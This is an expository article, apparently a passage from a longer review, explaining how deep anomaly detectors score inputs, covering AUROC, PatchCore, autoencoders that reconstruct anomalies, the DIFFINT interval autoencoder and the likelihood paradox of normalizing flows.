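# How deep anomaly detectors decide what is abnormal, and why this is poorly understood

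## How a deep anomaly detector scores an input, and what understanding it would require

Anomaly detection is the part of machine learning that finds observations that do not fit with the rest. Banks use it to flag payments that may be fraudulent, network operators use it to detect intruders, and factories use it to catch damaged parts before they ship. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". In the paper's probabilistic version of this definition, normal inputs follow some distribution, and an anomaly is an input from a region where that distribution has very low density. In most applications nobody knows the distribution, so people have to build the detector from examples, nearly all of them normal.

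Anomaly detection differs from ordinary classification mainly in how few abnormal examples are available. A classifier that separates cats from dogs learns from many labelled pictures of each. A screw factory has thousands of photographs of good screws and perhaps a handful of bad ones, and the next bad screw may have a defect nobody there has seen before. The usual approach is therefore to fit a model to normal data alone, meaning the examples that define what the detector should accept, and to treat departure from the model as a sign of an anomaly. In practice, the normal data often contains a few unnoticed anomalies. A deep anomaly detector does this with a neural network, which supplies its own description of the input instead of using measurements an engineer chose.

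### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

The detector computes a single number for each input, called the anomaly score, and a higher score means a larger departure from normal. An operator picks a threshold and flags every input whose score reaches it. A normal input that gets flagged is a false alarm, and an anomaly that scores below the threshold is missed. The false negative rate is the share of true anomalies that are missed.

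Suppose a detector scores nine screws. The five good ones get 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.9 and 2.6, and the four defective ones get 1.5, 2.2, 3.4 and 5.0. Three possible thresholds give three quite different inspection lines:

| Threshold | Defective screws missed | False negative rate | Good screws flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 2.0 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
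| 3.0 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A fraud team that can investigate only a limited number of alerts a day needs most of its highest-scoring cases to be real fraud, whereas a clinic that screens for disease will accept many false alarms to avoid sending a sick patient home. An operator can set the threshold without any examples of anomalies, by placing it where, say, only 5% of normal examples score higher. This fixes the false alarm rate, but the false negative rate remains unknown because it depends on anomalies that nobody has collected yet.

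Since costs differ between users and change over time, researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the false alarm rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The nine screws form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one defective and one good screw. The defective screw scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85.

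The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all nine would leave it at 0.85. Ruff and colleagues warn that it can also overstate a detector's performance when anomalies make up a tiny fraction of the test set. It also doesn't show why the worst screw scored 5.0, which might be due to its bent thread or to a shadow on the table.

### Features, distances and pooling

Deep anomaly detectors differ widely in design. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) showed that several of the main families still compute their scores in the same three steps, though some skip a step. The first step extracts features, turning the input into an embedding, which is the vector of internal activations the network uses to represent it. The second measures the distance between that vector and some template of normality. The third pools several distances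 into one number.

Density models estimate how probable an input is under the normal data and use the negative logarithm of that probability as the score. In the simplest of them, kernel density estimation, every training example $x_j$ is a template, there is no feature step, and the score is (up to constants) a soft minimum over squared distances:

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_j \exp\left(-\gamma\,\|x-x_j\|^2\right)$$

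The nearest examples dominate the sum, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly. Deep density models fit the scheme less neatly. For instance, a normalizing flow is a network that maps each input reversibly to a code $z$, usually with a Gaussian distribution over the codes. Its score is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2$, half the squared distance from the code to the origin, minus the logarithm of the factor by which the mapping stretches volume around the input. This second term is not a distance. Models of this kind also sometimes assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

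An autoencoder compresses an input $x$ into a low-dimensional code and reconstructs a copy $r(x)$ from it. Its score is the reconstruction error $\|x-r(x)\|^2$, so the template for each input is its own reconstruction. The method assumes that a network trained only on normal data will reconstruct anomalies badly, but some autoencoders reconstruct them very well.

A one-class network learns an embedding $\phi$ that places normal inputs close to a fixed centre $c$, which serves as the single template. The score of an input $x$ is the squared distance $\|\phi(x)-c\|^2$.

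PatchCore is the detector whose parts are easiest to inspect one at a time. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for factory inspection. PatchCore starts from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The network turns an image into a grid of vectors, each describing a small patch. PatchCore takes these vectors from the middle layers, averages each with its neighbours, and stores the results for all normal training images in a memory bank $M$. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) puts the size of such a bank at some 200,000 vectors for a product with 200 to 300 training images. To reduce this number, PatchCore keeps only a subset, which a greedy procedure picks so that no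 discarded vector lies far from a retained one.

A test image $x$ yields its own collection of patch vectors $P(x)$. For each of them PatchCore finds the nearest entry in the bank, and the largest of these nearest distances is the raw score:

$$s^* = \max_{p\in P(x)}\;\min_{m\in M}\;\|p-m\|_2$$

Let $p^*$ be the patch with that largest distance and $m^*$ its nearest entry in the bank. The final score multiplies the raw one by a weight:

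$$s = \left(1-\frac{\exp\|p^*-m^*\|_2}{\sum_{m\in N_b(m^*)}\exp\|p^*-m\|_2}\right)\cdot s^*$$

Here $N_b(m^*)$ is the set of the $b$ bank entries closest to $m^*$. The weight accounts for cases where the best match is itself rare among the normal patches. Suppose the raw score is 2 and $b=3$, counting $m^*$ among its own neighbours. If all three neighbours lie at distance 2 from the test patch, the fraction is 1/3 and the final score drops to 1.33. If $m^*$ lies at distance 2 but the other two lie at distance 5, the fraction is about 0.02 and the final score is 1.95. A patch that resembles only one unusual normal example thus scores higher than a patch at the same distance from a well-populated region. The weight can never fall below $1-1/b$, so it matters little when $b$ is large. The 2026 paper on memory bank correction drops the weight and averages each patch's distance over its nine nearest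 entries, which makes the score less sensitive to a single odd entry in the bank.

In terms of the three steps, the borrowed network supplies the features and the bank supplies the templates. The detector then pools twice, taking the minimum over the bank and then the maximum over the patches, so one strange patch is enough to flag a whole image.

### Different kinds of abnormal

Three related problems share many of these methods, and their names get mixed up. Anomaly detection in the strict sense starts with a single set of normal data and no class labels within it. Out-of-distribution detection usually starts with a classifier trained to recognise, for example, ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and the task is to notice when an input comes from a different source, such as a photograph of a house number. Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*, point out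 that in this setting the labels of the normal classes are available during training, and the system must still classify accurately while rejecting inputs that don't belong. Novel-category detection, often called open-set recognition, is narrower still, because the input is the same general kind of thing as the training data, such as a clear photograph of an animal, but belongs to a species missing from the training classes.

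Anomaly detection, out-of-distribution detection and novelty detection are formally nearly the same problem. Ruff and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution detection reduces to asking whether an input lies outside the high-density regions of the distribution of normal data, and that detecting novel categories fits the same framework. The difference still matters to anyone studying mechanisms. A detector built on a network trained to tell ten classes apart uses an embedding full of features that separate those classes, while a detector trained on unlabelled images of screws has no such features to use.

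A second distinction is between anomalies of appearance and anomalies of meaning. A cut in a carpet is an anomaly of appearance, because the texture is wrong in one place but the object is still a carpet. A dog among cats is an anomaly of meaning, even though every patch of its fur may look ordinary. Ruff and colleagues note that a white dog can be closer to a white cat, pixel by pixel, than the white cat is to other cats. Factory inspection mostly involves anomalies of appearance, though there are also logical anomalies, which fall between the two kinds because each component is flawless but the number of components is wrong. A detector that works well on cut carpet may rely on features that are useless for detecting dogs, so its AUROC in one setting is a poor predictor of its AUROC in the other.

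### What it would mean to understand a detector

A detection mechanism is the rule a trained detector actually follows to turn inputs into scores, which may differ from what its designers intended. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) gives a good example of this difference. A bank wants to catch fraud, meaning the use of unethical means to obtain goods or money. The detector it buys responds to unusually high payments and to payments from places where the card has never been used. The explanation software that came with the detector attributes one flagged payment to its having taken place at midnight. This example involves three different definitions of an anomaly. The bank's definition is the goal, the detector's is the mechanism, and the software's is a false claim about the mechanism.

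The scoring rule of a detector like PatchCore takes two lines to write, and its weights can be inspected, so anyone with enough patience could compute a score by hand. But the formula doesn't specify what a distance of 2 between two activation vectors corresponds to in the image. It could be a scratch, a slight change of colour, a bit of blur or the grain of the camera sensor. Understanding the mechanism requires a rule that relates scores to such properties. The rule should predict the scores of inputs that weren't used to find it, including inputs on which the detector will fail. It should also predict how the score changes when someone alters the relevant property and leaves the rest of the image alone.

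Most explanations in this field cover only one alarm at a time. They are usually attributions, which divide a single score among the parts of the input and, for images, take the form of a heatmap. *Agentic AI for autonomous anomaly management in complex systems* (2025) reserves the term "global explanation" for an account of a detector's overall logic, and lists separately the methods that measure how much each input feature contributed to a score. Collecting more heatmaps does not by itself reveal the overall logic. A thousand heatmaps that all highlight scratches are compatible with a rule about sharp edges, dark lines, or the absence of the expected texture, but these rules would not all treat a pale stain with soft edges the same way.

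Calling a detector "explainable" hides this gap. *Explainable Deep Convolutional Multi-Type Anomaly Detection* (George et al., 2025) lists PatchCore among techniques designed for explainable anomaly detection. PatchCore produces a map of the patches that lie far from the bank, which helps a technician know where to look. But the map doesn't show what is strange about those patches in terms of the network's features.

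Some methods explain an anomaly without examining the detector. They take a flagged input and search for the subset of its measurements on which it differs most from the rest of the data. Pang and colleagues accept that this works with any detector, but argue that for the same reason it cannot give "a genuine understanding of the mechanisms underlying specific detection models". This seems right, because if two detectors flag the same payment for unrelated reasons, a method that uses only the payment and the data must return the same explanation for both, and that explanation will be wrong for at least one of them.

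How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A fraud investigator may only want to know what is odd about the payment, and a description of the data can serve that purpose better than a faithful description of a bad detector. Li and colleagues treat explaining data without a model as a legitimate task of its own, but such an explanation is not evidence of how the detector works.

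Other methods do use the detector, to differing degrees. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (Yuan and Wu, 2022) describes perturbation methods, which remove or replace parts of the input and record how the output changes, and gradient methods, which calculate how sensitive the output is to each input feature. Perturbation requires only the ability to run the detector, so it can reveal what the score depends on without revealing how the network computes it. Methods that trace the computation layer by layer, from the score back to the pixels, can reveal more. They also involve choices about how to split a score between inputs that act together, and a different choice can produce a different heatmap for the same alarm. An explanation that traces the computation is therefore more likely to describe the mechanism correctly, but it still needs the tests above.

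### Why the mechanisms remain obscure

Recent work describes the situation much as the older surveys do. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection*, write that traditional statistical methods are simple and interpretable while deep networks can handle complex data, and they look to hybrids of the two for more transparency. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) states that deep detectors "give no native explanation". According to *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026), most training-free detectors, such as PatchCore, typically provide only scores or heatmaps.

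Deep anomaly detectors are poorly understood partly because researchers have paid too little attention to explaining them. Li and colleagues collect complaints going back a decade that the field has focused on accuracy and stopped at producing a ranking. Other obstacles come from the task itself, and more attention would not remove them.

Nobody specifies the anomalies in advance. With a classifier of cats and dogs, one can ask which features separate the two classes and check the answer against pictures of both. A detector is trained on only one class, normal data. Training shapes the scores of normal inputs, and the scores of all other inputs are a by-product of how the network happens to generalize beyond that data. Pang and colleagues add that anomalies differ from each other as much as they differ from normal data. In surveillance video, for example, a robbery, a burglary and a traffic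 accident look very little alike. So a rule that explains a detector's response to one type of anomaly may not apply to another, and there is no complete list of types to check. Yuan and Wu describe detectors trained only on normal samples as a challenge to interpret, because most explanation methods were designed for labelled data.

Some inputs are abnormal because something is missing. Ruff and colleagues give an example using MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, drawn in white on black. For a detector trained on these digits, an entirely black image is plainly an anomaly, and they ask how it should be explained. Each black pixel is unremarkable, since most pixels in any digit image are black. The image is abnormal because it has no stroke, but the missing stroke has no definite location, since a 1 and a 0 have strokes in different places. A heatmap has to distribute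 the anomaly score over the image's pixels. It can colour the whole image faintly or colour the middle, where strokes usually run, but a viewer would have trouble telling from either that the digit is missing.

The same happens in a factory when a component is missing and the area where it belonged shows clean, normal background. The method in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* can explain some of these absences in words, by reporting how many objects of a type it counted and how many there normally are. This works only for things the method can count.

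Benchmarks reveal little of this because they test how a detector ranks inputs, not the reasons for the ranking. MVTec AD, the standard benchmark for industrial detectors, has 5,354 images, 1,725 of them in the test set, covering 15 categories of products and surfaces such as bottles, screws, wood and carpet. The training images are all normal, and the defects in the test images are marked pixel by pixel. Most benchmarks lack such marks, which can be used to check whether a heatmap covers the defect, but an AUROC for whole images doesn't use them.

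Suppose someone photographed the four defective screws from the earlier example in slightly dimmer light than the others. A detector of dim light could then produce the same nine scores as a detector of bent threads, and the same 0.85. Researchers call it the Clever Hans effect when correct outputs rest on irrelevant parts of the input. Kauffmann and colleagues make the more general point that it is hard to assemble a set of anomalies representing all the ways an input can be abnormal, so a test with labelled anomalies may badly overestimate or underestimate a detector's performance. Test sets that researchers build by labelling some classes of an ordinary image collection "anomalous" cover an especially narrow range of anomalies.

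Finally, the features often come from a network trained for a different task. PatchCore's network learned to name the objects in everyday photographs, so its features are the ones that were useful for that. Roth and colleagues avoided the deepest layers because features there are biased towards natural image classification, which has little overlap with industrial inspection, and they chose the middle layers as a compromise. This reduces the bias, but it doesn't establish which properties of a metal surface the remaining features pick up, since nobody selected them with metal surfaces in mind.

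This also gives some reason to doubt the hybrids that Huang and colleagues recommend. Putting a clustering method or a spherical boundary on top of a network makes the last step easy to describe, but the network's features remain as hard to interpret as before. An engineer may know the exact centre and radius of a sphere in an embedding with thousands of dimensions and still be unable to say whether a greasy fingerprint on a bottle would fall inside it.

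## Autoencoders that reproduce anomalies they were never shown

An autoencoder has two halves: an encoder, which turns an input $x$ of $n$ numbers into a code of $d$ numbers, and a decoder, which turns the code into the copy $r(x)$. Usually $d$ is much smaller than $n$, and this narrow middle is the bottleneck. Training adjusts the weights of both halves to make the reconstruction error $\|x-r(x)\|^2$, which later serves as the anomaly score, as small as possible on normal data. (Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to split a network's activations into features, serve another purpose.)

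The argument for this score is that a short code can't hold everything about an arbitrary input, so training fills it with whatever normal inputs have in common. The autoencoder should therefore do badly at copying an input that lacks those regularities. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, credits early evidence for this premise to a 2014 paper by Sakurada and Yairi. But it remains an assumption, because training lowers the error on normal data and does nothing to raise it on other data.

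### What a linear autoencoder copies

Suppose an autoencoder compresses two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, into a single number, and the normal inputs lie near the origin and close to the line $x_1=x_2$. The best linear encoder computes the average $z=(x_1+x_2)/2$, and the decoder returns $(z,z)$.

| Input | Code | Copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.9), normal | 1 | (1, 1) | 0.02 |
| (0.5, −0.5), close to the normal data | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 |
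| (10, 10), far from the normal data | 10 | (10, 10) | 0 |

The network copies (10,10) perfectly, so this obvious anomaly scores lower than a typical normal input, and no useful threshold can flag it. The score measures distance to the line, which extends forever in both directions, but the data occupies only a short stretch of it.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that every linear autoencoder has this defect, building on an analysis that Bourlard and Kamp published in 1988. They start with principal component analysis, which finds the $d$ directions along which the data varies most. Let the columns of $V$ be those directions, and subtract the mean from the data. The copy of an input $x$, written as a row, is then $xVV^\top$. Now take any combination of the directions, $a=cV^\top$. Because the columns are perpendicular and of length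 1, $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix, and the copy of $a$ is

$$aVV^\top = cV^\top VV^\top = cV^\top = a.$$

The error is zero however long $c$ is. A point can therefore move outwards from the edge of the data along these directions, as far as we like from every training example, without raising its score. A linear autoencoder trained to its optimum uses the same directions, so the proof also applies to it.

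An autoencoder can also reproduce anomalies that lie between separate groups of normal data. For example, with three measurements, some normal inputs might have the form $(t,0,0)$ and the rest $(0,t,0)$. A linear network that copies both kinds must also copy their sums, so $(1,1,0)$ gets an anomaly score of 0 although it resembles neither group. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, call this "join blindness". They show that only a nonlinear network can copy the two lines without also copying the whole plane that contains them.

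### From straight lines to handwritten digits

Most modern networks are nonlinear because of units called ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Within the normal data, different units switch on for different inputs, which lets the network follow a curved shape. Bouman and Heskes suggest that no further units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network is linear from there outwards. The argument about (10,10) then applies again, though less exactly, because the encoder and decoder may no longer match.

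In experiments on artificial data, autoencoders compressed points with two measurements into a single number. The training data were 100 points from each of one or two round clusters, or from a noisy parabola. Networks with ReLUs reconstructed points in some regions well outside the training data almost perfectly. With a single cluster, the error in those regions was lower than in much of the area the normal points occupied. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, did not extrapolate past a single cluster, but with two clusters they reconstructed a band of points between the clusters better than many normal points.

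For images, Bouman and Heskes trained a small convolutional autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST, with a code of only two numbers. A code this short can be searched exhaustively: they laid a grid over all plausible codes, decoded each into an image, and ran that image through the network again. Near the code (−4.2, −5.2) they found an image that shares some strokes with the training digits but is none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the best-copied training image had an error of 8.47. A network trained on 0 and 1 yielded a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, against a training minimum of 1.61. (The paper defines the error as a mean over pixels, but with pixel values between 0 and 1 a mean could never reach 8.47, so these figures are presumably sums. The comparison holds either way.)

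These examples show that an autoencoder can reproduce some anomalies, but they don't show how many naturally occurring anomalies go unflagged. The decoder generated the anomalous images itself, so it was certain to be able to produce them, and someone then had to pick out the worst. An attacker could do the same, which matters in intrusion detection. The bad regions were also hard to find with some random seeds and some choices of digits, and they sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. One region that looked suspicious in the network for 0 and 1 contained slanted 1s, which are normal. Bouman and Heskes conclude that an autoencoder can appear to work well even though nobody can tell from normal data alone whether it will fail later.

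Yamaç and colleagues rebuilt the network with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits and tested it on real handwriting, with the other seven digits as anomalies. It reached an AUROC of 0.866. A detector with the same design as the one that accepted a meaningless squiggle therefore ranks most real digits correctly, so it is still useful even though the earlier paper's title calls such detectors unreliable. The failures on real digits also follow a pattern. In a version of the network with a longer code, an 8 gets a large error but a 1 gets a small one, which Yamaç and colleagues attribute to the position of the 1 within the space spanned by the three normal digits.

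Stronger evidence that autoencoders miss ordinary anomalies comes from particle physics. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) trained an autoencoder on simulated jets from events that produce top quarks, describing each jet by eight measurements. It then tested the autoencoder on simulated semivisible jets, hypothetical sprays of particles, some of which would be invisible dark matter. When the error on normal jets reached its minimum, the area under the curve was close to 0.5, about what random guessing would give. Detection had been better earlier in training, but as the network improved at reproducing normal jets, it also improved at reproducing semivisible ones.

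### Bottlenecks and shortcuts

A popular explanation for such failures is that the network has learned to copy any input. If the code is as long as the input, the encoder can pass every number through and the decoder can return it unchanged. Skip connections, which carry values from early layers directly to late ones, allow the same copying even when the code is short, because the values can bypass it. Researchers call this the "identical shortcut". A network that copies this way has an error near zero on every input, so its scores can't distinguish anomalies from normal inputs.

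Yamaç and colleagues trained an autoencoder on sharp photographs and tested whether it could detect degraded ones. It copied the most strongly blurred photographs almost as accurately as sharp ones, at 62.72 decibels compared with 63.04, where 10 more decibels means a tenth of the squared error. Its average AUROC over 16 kinds and degrees of degradation was 0.504, about the same as chance (0.5).

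A shorter code can stop an autoencoder from copying every input, but it doesn't prevent the other failures. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) proves that an autoencoder can't copy everything if its code is less than half as long as the feature vector feeding into it. Bouman and Heskes chose a two-number code to rule out copying every input, but their network still reproduced images unlike any training digit. The CMS Collaboration repeated its experiment with codes of five, four, three and two numbers instead of six, and the detector still failed.

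An autoencoder with a long code doesn't always learn to copy everything, either. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) tested autoencoders without a bottleneck on many kinds of data and found that they could detect anomalies reasonably well. It concludes that learning to copy everything is harder than people had assumed. A code can also be too short. When Yamaç and colleagues lengthened the code of the digit network from two numbers to nine, the AUROC rose from 0.866 to 0.893. They argue that a very short code loses details that distinguish one normal group from another, which raises the scores of normal inputs and causes false alarms.

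### Where the reconstruction error works, and repairs

Autoencoders remain in use because they often detect anomalies. A plain autoencoder had the third-best average rank in a comparison, described below, of 23 detectors on 48 tables of numerical data. CMS notes that earlier studies had successfully used autoencoders to separate semivisible jets from light-quark jets.

Geometry accounts for much of this success. A linear autoencoder that compresses the 784 pixels of an MNIST image to nine numbers can reproduce variation in only nine of 784 independent directions. On average, about 1% (9/784) of a random disturbance's squared size lies in those directions, and the other 99% goes into the anomaly score. Sensor noise and many kinds of corruption resemble random disturbances. Even the photograph autoencoder that copied blurred images almost perfectly had an AUROC of 1.000 on added noise.

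An autoencoder can miss an anomaly that is built from the same ingredients as normal data, or from fewer of them. Top-quark jets are varied, and some closely resemble semivisible jets, so a network that reproduces all top-quark jets can nearly reproduce semivisible jets too. Blurred photographs are easy to reproduce because blurring only removes detail. Yamaç and colleagues also tested a variational autoencoder, which forces its codes to follow a simple distribution and tends to lose fine detail. It reproduced the most strongly blurred photographs at 37.01 decibels and the normal, sharp ones at 27.59, so the blurred photographs had roughly a ninth of the error. Its AUROC on blur was 0.133, far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

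Whether an autoencoder works thus depends on the anomalies, which its users usually don't have. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of detectors for medical images, found that adjusting the length of the code was the most effective way to get good performance from an autoencoder. Researchers still find the best length by looking at test results, the paper notes, but a hospital with only healthy scans can't do that.

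The repairs of 2025 and 2026 mostly add a penalty for copying things that are not normal, which ordinary training lacks. CMS treats the reconstruction error as an energy and assigns each input a probability proportional to $\exp(-\|x-r(x)\|^2)$, up to the scaling of the error. During training, a random walk that drifts towards low errors collects samples of what the network copies well. Training then reduces the Wasserstein distance between these samples and the real normal data, which measures how far the points in one set must move to match the other. If the network copies (10,10), the walk can end up there, and that sample's distance from the data increases the penalty. The repaired detector separated semivisible jets from top-quark jets well, even with every hidden layer wider than the input. However, computing the Wasserstein distance takes about 90% of the time spent on each training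 batch, and the demonstration used only eight measurements per jet, so it is unclear how well the method would work on images.

Yamaç and colleagues instead damage normal inputs on purpose. They train the autoencoder so that its copy of a damaged input is close to the clean original and at least a set distance from the damaged version. A second autoencoder is trained the same way on the codes of the first. On the photographs, the average AUROC rose from 0.504 to 0.941. The detector reached 0.958 on rainy images and 0.985 on underwater images, although the artificial damage, which included blur and noise, included neither of these. The gain on the digits was smaller, from 0.866 to 0.929 with all the additions, and nearly half of it came from lengthening the code. The method's guarantee covers only inputs close to the damaged examples used in training.

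A third repair changes how training weighs errors. In *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Hoang and Huynh (2026) compress very large feature values so that they can't dominate the loss, and report an AUROC of 0.990 on MVTec AD. This is a strong result for factory defects, but a high AUROC alone doesn't show that the network has stopped copying anomalies. Bouman and Heskes recommend checking this more directly by searching the space of codes for clearly wrong images with low reconstruction error. When codes are too long for a grid search, they suggest an optimization procedure.

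### DIFFINT and readable intervals

Even a repaired autoencoder has a code that nobody can read. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (Diop and Plantevit, 2026) proposes DIFFINT, an autoencoder for numerical tables. Each of its 200 units defines a box with one interval for every feature (column), and the code consists of a row's memberships in these boxes. For a wine dataset, one unit's intervals include −0.68 to 0.48 for feature 0 and −0.84 to 0.50 for feature 2, with all features rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

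The network has to be able to learn the ends of the intervals, so they are soft. For unit $k$ and feature $j$, with interval $[l_{kj},u_{kj}]$, the membership is

$$I_{kj}(x_j)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{x_j-l_{kj}}{\tau}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{u_{kj}-x_j}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\tau=0.1$ sets how gradual the edges are. With an interval from −0.7 to 0.7, a value of 0 has a membership of almost 1, a value of 0.7 has 0.5, and a value of 0.9 has 0.12. DIFFINT multiplies the memberships of all features within a unit and divides by the total over all units:

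$$f_k(x)=\frac{\prod_j I_{kj}(x_j)}{\sum_r \prod_j I_{rj}(x_j)}.$$

These 200 numbers are the code. An ordinary two-layer network decodes them into a copy of the input, and the anomaly score is the average absolute difference between the input and the copy. Training uses only normal data.

This design addresses the problem with (10,10). When an input moves past the ends of all the boxes, the products for all units shrink by the same factor, and the division cancels that factor. The code and therefore the copy stop changing, so the error grows with distance. But DIFFINT also clips each feature of a test input to the range seen in training. If both measurements ran from −1 to 1 in the normal data, (10,10) becomes (1,1) before scoring and gets the same score as a normal input at the top of both ranges. Clipping seems to matter little in practice, since turning it off changed the AUROC by at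 most 0.012 on three datasets.

Diop and Plantevit prove a lower bound on the reconstruction error of distant inputs, but only under strict conditions. The input must lie beyond the boxes on every feature the boxes constrain, and the decoder must be of a restricted kind that lowered the mean AUROC on six datasets from 0.908 to 0.851. At the paper's usual setting, no test anomaly in the cardio dataset met the feature condition. For anomalies with only a few unusual features, the theory predicts that the matching units lose weight, but it gives no bound on the error.

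The main test compared DIFFINT with 22 other detectors on 48 datasets from ADBench, a benchmark collection for anomaly detection, with ten random seeds each. DIFFINT had the best average rank, 4.10 by AUROC and 4.16 by a measure that emphasizes rare anomalies. LUNAR, a detector based on nearest neighbours, followed at 6.00 by AUROC, and the plain autoencoder ranked 7.42. Differences in rank smaller than 5.01 were not statistically significant, so the test does not separate DIFFINT from these two or from four other methods. Most of the other detectors were also at a disadvantage because they trained on data containing anomalies. Among the four detectors trained on normal data alone, DIFFINT had an average rank of 1.69 and the plain autoencoder 2.50. The readable code therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy on these data.

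Diop and Plantevit go further and claim that the explanation and the score "share one mechanism", which is only partly right. The intervals determine the code exactly, so anyone can check which boxes an input falls into. But the score is the difference between the input and the decoder's reconstruction from that code, and the decoder is an opaque network with 128 hidden units. In the linear example, the point (0.5, −0.5) has an ordinary value on each feature and lies well inside a box from −0.7 to 0.7 on both. The decoder learned from data on the diagonal, so it may well return something near (0, 0), and the score would then be high even though the point violates no interval. Diop and Plantevit acknowledge that anomalies visible only in combinations of features are a blind spot of the detector, and that no feature-by-feature explanation can cover them.

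The boxes are also less clear-cut than the wine example suggests. On five datasets, the intervals covered on average 70% of a feature's range, and a unit constrained about 17 of 20 features. To test whether the intervals matter for the score, Diop and Plantevit took normal inputs and moved the most important features, as ranked by their method, across the ends of the intervals. The score rose about 1.5 times as much as when they moved random features, and the important features had the larger effect for 69% of the inputs. This supports the ranking, but moving a feature affects the score both through the code and directly, because the score compares the copy with the moved value. Separating these effects would require changing the memberships while keeping the input fixed, and measuring how the copy changes.

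## Generative models that rate unfamiliar images as more probable

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reported that deep generative models trained on images of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability densities to photographs of house numbers than to animals and vehicles. Bishop had proposed in 1994 that a low density should indicate an anomaly. This approach seemed to avoid the main weakness of autoencoders, whose training does nothing to raise the error on abnormal data. A density has to add up to 1 over the whole input space, so a model that raises it on normal data must lower it elsewhere. The 2018 result became known as the likelihood paradox, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

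### How a normalizing flow scores an image

A normalizing flow maps an image $x$ reversibly to a code $z=f(x)$ of the same length, and training pushes the codes of normal images towards a simple distribution $p_Z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of the image follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is high when the code is close to the origin, and the second, the volume term, accounts for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Suppose the inputs are single numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The flow $f(x)=10x$ gives their codes a standard deviation of 1, as required. It also stretches every interval to ten times its length, so the density of an input is ten times the density of its code. At $x=0$, the code has a density of 0.40 and the input has a density of 4.0.

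A density can thus exceed 1. It must be multiplied by a volume (here, the length of an interval) to give a probability, and much of the dispute depends on this difference between density and probability.

Training adjusts $f$ to maximize the average $\log p(x)$ over the normal images, which keeps their anomaly scores, $-\log p(x)$, low. Papers on the subject call $p(x)$ the image's likelihood. Flows are convenient for studying likelihood because they compute it exactly, while variational autoencoders give only a lower bound.

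### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a flow for images, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. They tested the flow on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. They repeated the experiment with Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothes, and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. The results are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's likelihood divided by how many numbers the image contains, so a lower value means a more probable image.

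| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The difference of 1.075 bits between the first two rows adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in each image. On a geometric average, the flow gives an image of a house number about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a photograph of the kind it was trained on. The whole distribution of likelihoods shifts, so a few odd images can't account for the difference. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, later measured an AUROC of 0.055 for Glow on this pair, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

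Reversing the sign of the score would not repair the detector, because Glow already reaches an AUROC of 0.991 with SVHN as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies. The reversal would lower that to 0.009, while raising the 0.055 obtained with the datasets swapped to 0.945.

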